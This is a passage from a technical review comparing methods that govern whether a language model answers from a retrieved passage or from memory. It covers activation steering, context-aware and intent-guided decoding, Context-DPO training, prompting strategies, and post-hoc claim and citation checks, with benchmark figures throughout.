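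Steering reduces accuracy when there is no conflict to resolve, so leaving it on for every question would introduce errors. On questions the model had answered perfectly without a false passage, steering towards memory reduced accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the test set, and steering towards the context reduced it to between 85.5% and 91.7%.

It's also unclear how much of Lou's direction concerns conflict between the passage and the model's memory. The team built two more directions for comparison, one from passages that agreed with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. Both pointed nearly the same way as the original and also steered the model, though less strongly. So the direction may partly reflect the presence of any passage in the prompt. Lou and colleagues call it a useful control, not a complete account of how a model selects its source.

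Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to steer a model towards the context or towards its memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. A multiplier of 3 was enough to make a model copy from the context, and the change worked at several places in the prompt. Restoring the memorised answer took a multiplier of 30, worked only at the words of the planted answer and disrupted the model's fluency. Yu's single head showed the same imbalance. In Lou's results on NQ-Swap, however, Llama gained 23.1 points when steered towards memory and 6.1 when steered towards the context, while Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 towards memory and 19.3 towards the context. The imbalance seems to depend on the model and the method.

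### Questions that need both sources

A single value can represent a choice between two sources, but it can't show how much each contributes. A value in the middle might mean that the model is using both or neither. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested this on questions where context and memory agree, contradict each other or each supply part of the answer. Tarn's move to Milan is an example of the last kind, since the page gives the city and memory gives the country. Along a single direction, the values for these kinds of questions overlapped and clustered around zero.

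The team therefore learned two directions at right angles, one for context and one for memory. Across three models and four sets of questions, setting the two values without an instruction gave the same answer as a written instruction in 83% to 96% of cases. One of the instructions was to consider both sources, an option that Minder's task lacks. The finding is consistent with Minder's result, which concerns only conflicts where the model must choose one source, but it suggests that a permissive prompt, which asks a model to combine its sources, does more than move a single value part of the way.

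Islam and colleagues also applied the method to longer replies based on documents, such as summaries. Replies that contained fabrication had, on average, a slightly higher value along the memory direction than the others. In 450 test cases, the team lowered this value to one typical of sound replies and raised the value along the context direction to its typical level. The number of replies that a larger model judged to contain fabrication fell from 243 to 193. Most of the fabrication remained, and the team accepts that memory is not its only cause.

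### Whether an unedited model uses the direction

Successful steering shows that setting an internal value can change the model's answer, but not that the model relies on that value when nobody interferes. Shifting the internal state far enough along some direction might produce the desired answer through a process the model never normally uses.

Shih and colleagues tested this with the false claims about colours that they presented either as certain or as rumour. Using prompts where the claim was true, they found a direction in the model's internal state that distinguished the two presentations. They then took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim, one as certain and one as rumour, and swapped their naturally occurring values along this direction at eight layers, leaving the rest of each state unchanged. If the model normally uses these values, the swap should make the rumour more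 persuasive and the firm claim less so.

Both happened. The team reports that the exchange closed 68% of the gap between firm claims and rumours in a Qwen model, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. These percentages add the effects of the two swaps, so a complete reversal would score 200%. On average, each swap closed about a third of the gap in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. The models seem to use these values, but much of the effect of a source's authority must come through other mechanisms.

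The direction also depended on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colours had only 15% of the effect of one learned from materials. With facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one subject still separated firm claims from rumours almost perfectly on the other, but exchanging values along it hardly changed the answers. The researchers made that exchange at one layer at a time instead of eight, which may explain some of the difference.

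These experiments varied the authority of a claim, not a grounding instruction, so they don't directly test Minder's direction. But they suggest caution in using it to check where an answer came from. Suppose Tarn ran an open model and read the value at layer 16 to see whether each answer came from the handbook. The value might correctly show which instruction the model had received but be a poor guide to which source the model had used. Tarn could neither read nor set the value in a commercial model that it can reach only over the internet.

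## Prompts compared with changes to decoding, training and output checks

Besides instructing a model or steering its internal values, developers can change how it picks each word, train it on examples of the behaviour they want, or check its answer after it has written it. Researchers who test these methods usually also run the same model with a prompt alone, which shows how far an instruction falls short.

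### Context-aware decoding

*Decoding* is the step that turns a model's probabilities into a word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed this step with a method called *context-aware decoding*. For every word, the program runs the model once with the retrieved passage and once without it, then favours words that the passage made more probable. If the two runs give a word $w$ the probabilities $p_{\text{with}}(w)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(w)$, its new probability is proportional to

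$$p_{\text{with}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(w)}{p_{\text{without}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$: 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the passage more influence. In one example, a document listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but Meta's LLaMA still answered that the country had won two. Adding the document makes "Three" much more probable, so the formula can raise it above "Two".

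With $\alpha = 1$, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the planted answer on 37.7% of the name-swapped passages in NQ-Swap, up from 9.6%. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained much less (73.0% to 77.1% for the largest version) and lost three percentage points on unedited passages. The inputs that Shi and colleagues print contain no grounding instruction, so these gains don't show how much the method would help a prompt that has one.

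The formula also changes probabilities when the passage and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.9 with or without the passage, while the passage raises a wrong word from 0.001 to 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the right word scores 0.9 and the wrong one scores 0.05 × 50, or 2.5, so the wrong word wins. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives a real example. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model correctly named Michael Gambon, both from memory and with a passage that repeated the name. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

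The new method usually chooses one of the two runs for each word instead of blending them. It beat the 2023 method by 26 to 42 percentage points on questions designed to expose this problem. In a smaller test on four samples of 100 questions, though, it scored within two points of the paper's ordinary prompt, a strict one that said "Using only the references above". In one sample, the passages contained a plausible wrong detail, such as a nearby year. Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% of those questions correctly from memory, 29% with the passage and the strict prompt, and 31% with the new method.

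### Intent-Guided Decoding

Context-aware decoding always pushes towards the passage. *When Context Misleads*, from August 2026, describes *Intent-Guided Decoding*, which can push either way. For each word, the program collects three sets of probabilities from the same model:

- The *user* set comes from the ordinary prompt, with the instruction, question and passages.
- The *context* set comes from a prompt to answer from a short extract of those passages.
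- The *memory* set comes from the question without passages, averaged over three wordings.

It combines them as

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{user}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}(w)}{p_{\text{memory}}(w)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A positive $\lambda$ favours the context and a negative one favours memory.

Suppose a Tarn employee asks about the notice period, and the search returns the mistyped page. The next word is either "three", from the page, or "eight", from memory. The probabilities here are invented:

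| | "three" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Context | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Memory | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Context divided by memory | 4 | 0.25 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, before rescaling | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, final | 86% | 14% |
| $\lambda = -0.5$, before rescaling | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| $\lambda = -0.5$, final | 27% | 73% |

The sign of $\lambda$ depends partly on what the user asked for. The program starts with a weight of 0.9 on the context in STRICT mode and 0.3 in TRUTH mode. It then compares the confidence of the context and memory sets, measured by how sharply each favours a few words. By the published formula, $\lambda$ stays positive in STRICT mode unless memory's confidence score is more than nine times the context's. In TRUTH mode it is negative unless the context's score is more than 2.3 times memory's. The program makes $\lambda$ smaller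 when the two sets agree, when the extract supports its answer poorly, or when the three memory prompts give different answers. If the memory set favours its own answer very strongly and the user set doesn't contradict it, the program skips these steps and returns the memorised answer.

### What the prompts achieved without the new decoding

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without the new decoding method. The STRICT prompt told the models to answer strictly according to the context. The TRUTH prompt told them to treat the context as possibly misleading and to put the factually correct answer first. The table shows the published accuracy figures averaged over the five models. In the last three sets, the passage supports a false answer. That answer counts as correct under the STRICT prompt, while the true answer counts as correct under the TRUTH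 prompt.

| Question set | STRICT, prompt only | STRICT, with decoding | TRUTH, prompt only | TRUTH, with decoding | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | 71.5% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 86.0% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 66.0% |
| SQuAD | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.4% | 83.6% | 28.6% |
| ConflictBank | 83.6% | 86.9% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| NQ-Swap | 59.7% | 68.7% | 34.2% | 62.5% | 71.7% |
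| CounterFact | 98.6% | 99.2% | 26.8% | 71.4% | 81.5% |

With the STRICT prompt, models made few errors on CounterFact's simple statements. They made more on NQ-Swap, where the new decoding added nine points on average and 18 for one Qwen model.

The TRUTH prompt left much more room for improvement. The models answered most of these conflict questions correctly with no passage, but they did much worse when given a false passage and an explicit warning, repeating the passage's false answer 57.9% of the time. The largest gain from the new decoding was 65.4 points, when Qwen3-32B went from 10.0% to 75.4% on CounterFact. So the model could still produce the right answer, but asking it to doubt the passage had not been enough.

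The study didn't test the models without an instruction, so it can't show how much the warning helped. It also omits the leading commercial models, and Lai and Huang's warning worked considerably better on one of them, GPT-5.1.

In TRUTH mode, the new decoding lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points on the three sets with good passages and raised it by 33.8 points on the conflict sets. If those averages held elsewhere, it would raise overall accuracy only where more than about one passage in ten was false. A negative $\lambda$ would also pull answers about Tarn's new leave policy back towards the old figure.

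### Context-DPO

Developers can instead train the model to prefer the passage, so that it needs no special prompt or decoding. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, did this with pairs of answers to the same question and false passage. The *faithful* answer in each pair follows the passage, and the *stubborn* one follows the real facts. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method that minimises

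$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_f)}{\pi_0(y_f)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_0(y_s)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $y_f$ and $y_s$ are the faithful and stubborn answers. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The quantity falls as the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

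The pairs come from ConFiQA, a collection of 18,000 questions that the team built from Wikidata facts about well-known people, places and works. A language model wrote a passage around each fact, and a program then replaced the answer throughout. A third of the questions need one fact, a third need a chain of two to four facts with one of them false, and a third need a chain in which every fact is false. In one question of the last type, the passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as the US president. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country, so the answer based on the passage is Komšić and the answer from memory is Charles III.

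The table gives the share of replies with the passage's answer for the original model, the opinion prompt and Context-DPO, in that order. (The team says this prompt includes an instruction, but its printed template has only the wording about Bob.)

| Model | One fact | Chain, one false link | Chain, all links false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 / 77.3 / 92.3% | 45.4 / 52.0 / 54.3% | 38.8 / 50.7 / 52.7% |
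| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 / 32.7 / 69.7% | 30.6 / 24.0 / 54.6% | 21.7 / 13.0 / 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 60.3 / 78.6% | 21.7 / 33.0 / 48.7% | 14.1 / 26.7 / 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 58.0 / 74.3% | 21.7 / 43.3 / 61.2% | 10.0 / 31.0 / 54.9% |

Training beat the prompt in every comparison, but by only about two points for Llama-2 on questions that required a chain of facts. Llama-3 followed the passage less often with the opinion prompt than with no special wording. Llama-3's memorisation ratio on single-fact questions still improved, from 55.3% to 48.2%, because memorised answers fell proportionally more than answers that followed the passage.

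The stubborn answers seem important to the training. When Bi and colleagues trained on the faithful answers alone, no figure rose by more than 2.1 points. *SFAD* (2026) reports the same pattern with newer training data, which also worked better than ConFiQA's. The amount of data may matter less. In *SI-FACT* (2025), a related method reached its best results with about 1,000 of its 12,000 training examples.

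Part of Context-DPO's advantage over prompting came from being tested on the same kind of item it was trained on. It led the opinion prompt by 15 to 37 points on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, but by only 5.5 to 11.1 points on edited Natural Questions passages.

ConFiQA's edits also leave clues that a passage is false. One passage turns *Gully Boy*, an Indian film, into an American one, but still sets it in the streets of Mumbai. This may be why GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the single-fact questions, though it had adopted most of ClashEval's false values. Training a model to accept such passages may teach it to overlook signs that a page is wrong, and it would then probably repeat Tarn's typing error more reliably. The team tested whether training had harmed the model's truthfulness, and scores moved by about two points at most. But that test supplied no passages, so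 it couldn't detect this problem.

### Prompts, decoding and training on the same questions

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares the three kinds of method. The table shows exact matches with the passage's answer on ConFiQA's single-fact questions and on FaithEval questions whose passages lead to a false conclusion. AdaCAD is a later form of context-aware decoding that sets $\alpha$ separately for each word. ProbeRAG, the paper's own method, detects sentences that conflict with the model's memory and trains the model to give those sentences more attention.

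| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, ConFiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, FaithEval | Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | Qwen3-8B, FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 49.0% | 53.1% | 64.2% | 23.8% |
| Opinion prompt | 67.4% | 15.1% | 69.2% | 13.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1% | 42.7% | 62.0% | 28.7% |
| AdaCAD | 48.1% | 47.7% | 68.3% | 58.2% |
| Context-DPO | 76.7% | 53.7% | 63.9% | 24.0% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 64.4% | 94.3% | 61.6% |

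On ConFiQA, the opinion prompt beat both decoding methods, and plain context-aware decoding did worse than just supplying the passage. Training with Context-DPO raised Llama's score by 27.7 points but left Qwen3's unchanged, so a developer can't assume that training will beat a good prompt on a different model.

The opinion prompt failed badly on FaithEval. Exact matching's penalty for extra words is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the more forgiving F1 score also fell with Mistral-7B, from 68.8 to 35.7.

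### Situated faithfulness

Context-DPO rewards a model for following the passage whether or not it is true. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, set a different goal, *situated faithfulness*, which means answering correctly whether the passage is right or wrong. To measure it, they average a model's accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones. A false passage doesn't give the model the right answer, so accuracy with false passages can't be expected to exceed closed-book accuracy. A model that knows 60% of the answers can therefore be expected to score at most 80%, even if it answers every question correctly when the passage is true.

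Two tested prompts ask a model to weigh the retrieved passage against its own memory. The shorter one warns that the passage may be wrong, tells the model to use its own judgment, and puts the passage after the question. The longer one has the model answer first from memory, then from the passage, and then reason about which answer deserves more trust.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of such arguments. When the model's memory was wrong, they got the preferred argument by telling it that the passage was right and asking it to explain why, and the rejected argument by telling it that the passage was wrong. When its memory was right, they swapped the preferred and rejected arguments. The table gives accuracy with true passages, then with false ones. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change at different rates.

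| Model | Method | TriviaQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary RAG prompt | 96.0 / 12.3% | 96.3 / 2.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Warning | 96.3 / 48.0% | 93.7 / 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Two answers, then reasoning | 92.3 / 71.3% | 82.7 / 47.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary RAG prompt | 96.0 / 12.0% | 91.3 / 2.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Warning | 90.0 / 23.3% | 89.3 / 11.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Two answers, then reasoning | 86.7 / 34.0% | 66.0 / 19.0% |
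| Llama-3-8B | The same, after training | 85.3 / 61.0% | 70.0 / 29.3% |

The warning helped GPT-4o mini a lot and Llama much less, which fits the poor results of the TRUTH prompt on open models. The longer procedure, which involved no training, brought GPT-4o mini within about ten points of its closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA (81.7%), even when every passage was false.

On FreshQA, the same procedure lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 13.6 points with true passages, and the trained Llama scored 21.3 points lower than the ordinary prompt. FreshQA's questions are the ones most like the case of Tarn's new leave policy. *SPARK* (2026) describes a later method that also trains on both examples where the model should follow the passage and examples where it should resist it.

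The study of Intent-Guided Decoding tested the longer procedure as a baseline and found it much weaker. Llama-3-8B scored 8.8% using it on TriviaQA with supporting passages, against 86.7% in the table above. The two teams built their passages differently, but a gap that large suggests a problem with the prompt or the code that parsed the replies, so the comparison is poor evidence against the procedure.

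### Checking claims after generation

Prompts, decoding changes and training all affect how likely the model is to make an unsupported claim. An output check is applied to the text the model has written, and can withhold an answer the model gave from memory despite being instructed not to.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that finds and repairs unsupported claims in answers. A trained detector first flags answers that seem to contain unsupported content. A program then splits each flagged answer into single claims, and a second model estimates the probability that the source supports each one. If the probability is below 50%, the system deletes the claim, rewrites it or replaces it with source text.

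One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement can change the subject, as when the program replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about the restaurant's menu.

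The team measured errors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked unsupported content. The detector caught 78.5% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. In the flagged answers, the claim checker caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported according to the human marks. As a result, repair altered 83.5% of the sound answers that reached it.

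These false alarm rates are probably overestimates, because *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's human annotators missed many errors.

The value of an alarm also depends on how often the answering model makes mistakes. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of answers with unsupported content in RAGTruth's question-answering section ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, both older models. If the detector's error rates carried over, it would raise about 35 correct alarms and 96 false ones on 1,000 GPT-4 answers, compared with about 402 correct and 49 false on 1,000 Llama-2-7B answers. As models improve, a checker with fixed error rates raises mostly false alarms.

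Repair lowered the share of answers with unsupported content, but the size of the drop depended heavily on which model judged the result. Deletion lowered the share by 39.2 percentage points with a Qwen model as judge, 26.1 with Llama and 4.3 with Gemma. Deletion did better than rewriting with all three judges, but it kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

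A support check can't catch a claim that a false page supports. "Three weeks" would pass, because Tarn's handbook does give that figure.

### Checking citations

Citations make checking easier because the program can go straight to the cited source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separates three checks: whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether the page supports the claim. In tests of AI agents that write research reports, more searching lowered factual accuracy while link and relevance scores stayed stable, so a checker that tests only links and relevance would miss the decline.

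SemanticCite, a 2025 tool, reads the full text of a cited source and classifies the citation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports its weighted accuracy as 84%. Such tools must open the source, so they fail without warning when the model has invented the web address. The 2026 paper therefore presents a separate tool that looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which can help tell a dead link from one that never existed.

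Tarn's problem is simpler because its chatbot cites pages from a known collection. A program can confirm that a cited page exists and was in the prompt. Any judgment about whether the page supports the claim can still be wrong, and the check misses claims without citations unless the system rejects them.

### Access and cost

A company's options depend on what its model supplier lets it see. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run their decoding method on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service did not provide the probabilities the method needs. A company that rents such a model can still change the prompt, ask for two answers and a comparison, or check the output.

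| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Main failure left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding instruction | Prompt | A sentence or two per request | The model may not follow it |
| Context-aware decoding | Probabilities for every candidate word | A second run of the model for each word | Can spoil right answers when nothing conflicts |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | Probabilities for every candidate word | Five runs per word instead of one, plus short trial answers | Can't supply facts the model never learned, and may restore outdated ones |
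| Context-DPO | Weights | Training data and one round of training | Repeats false pages |
| Two answers, then reasoning | Prompt | Two extra answers and a written comparison | Rejects some true updates |
| The same, after training | Weights | Training, plus the longer replies | Rejects some true updates |
| Claim checks | Answer and passages | A model's judgment on each claim | Passes false claims that a page supports |
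| Citation checks | Answer and cited pages | Opening and judging each cited page | Misses claims without citations |
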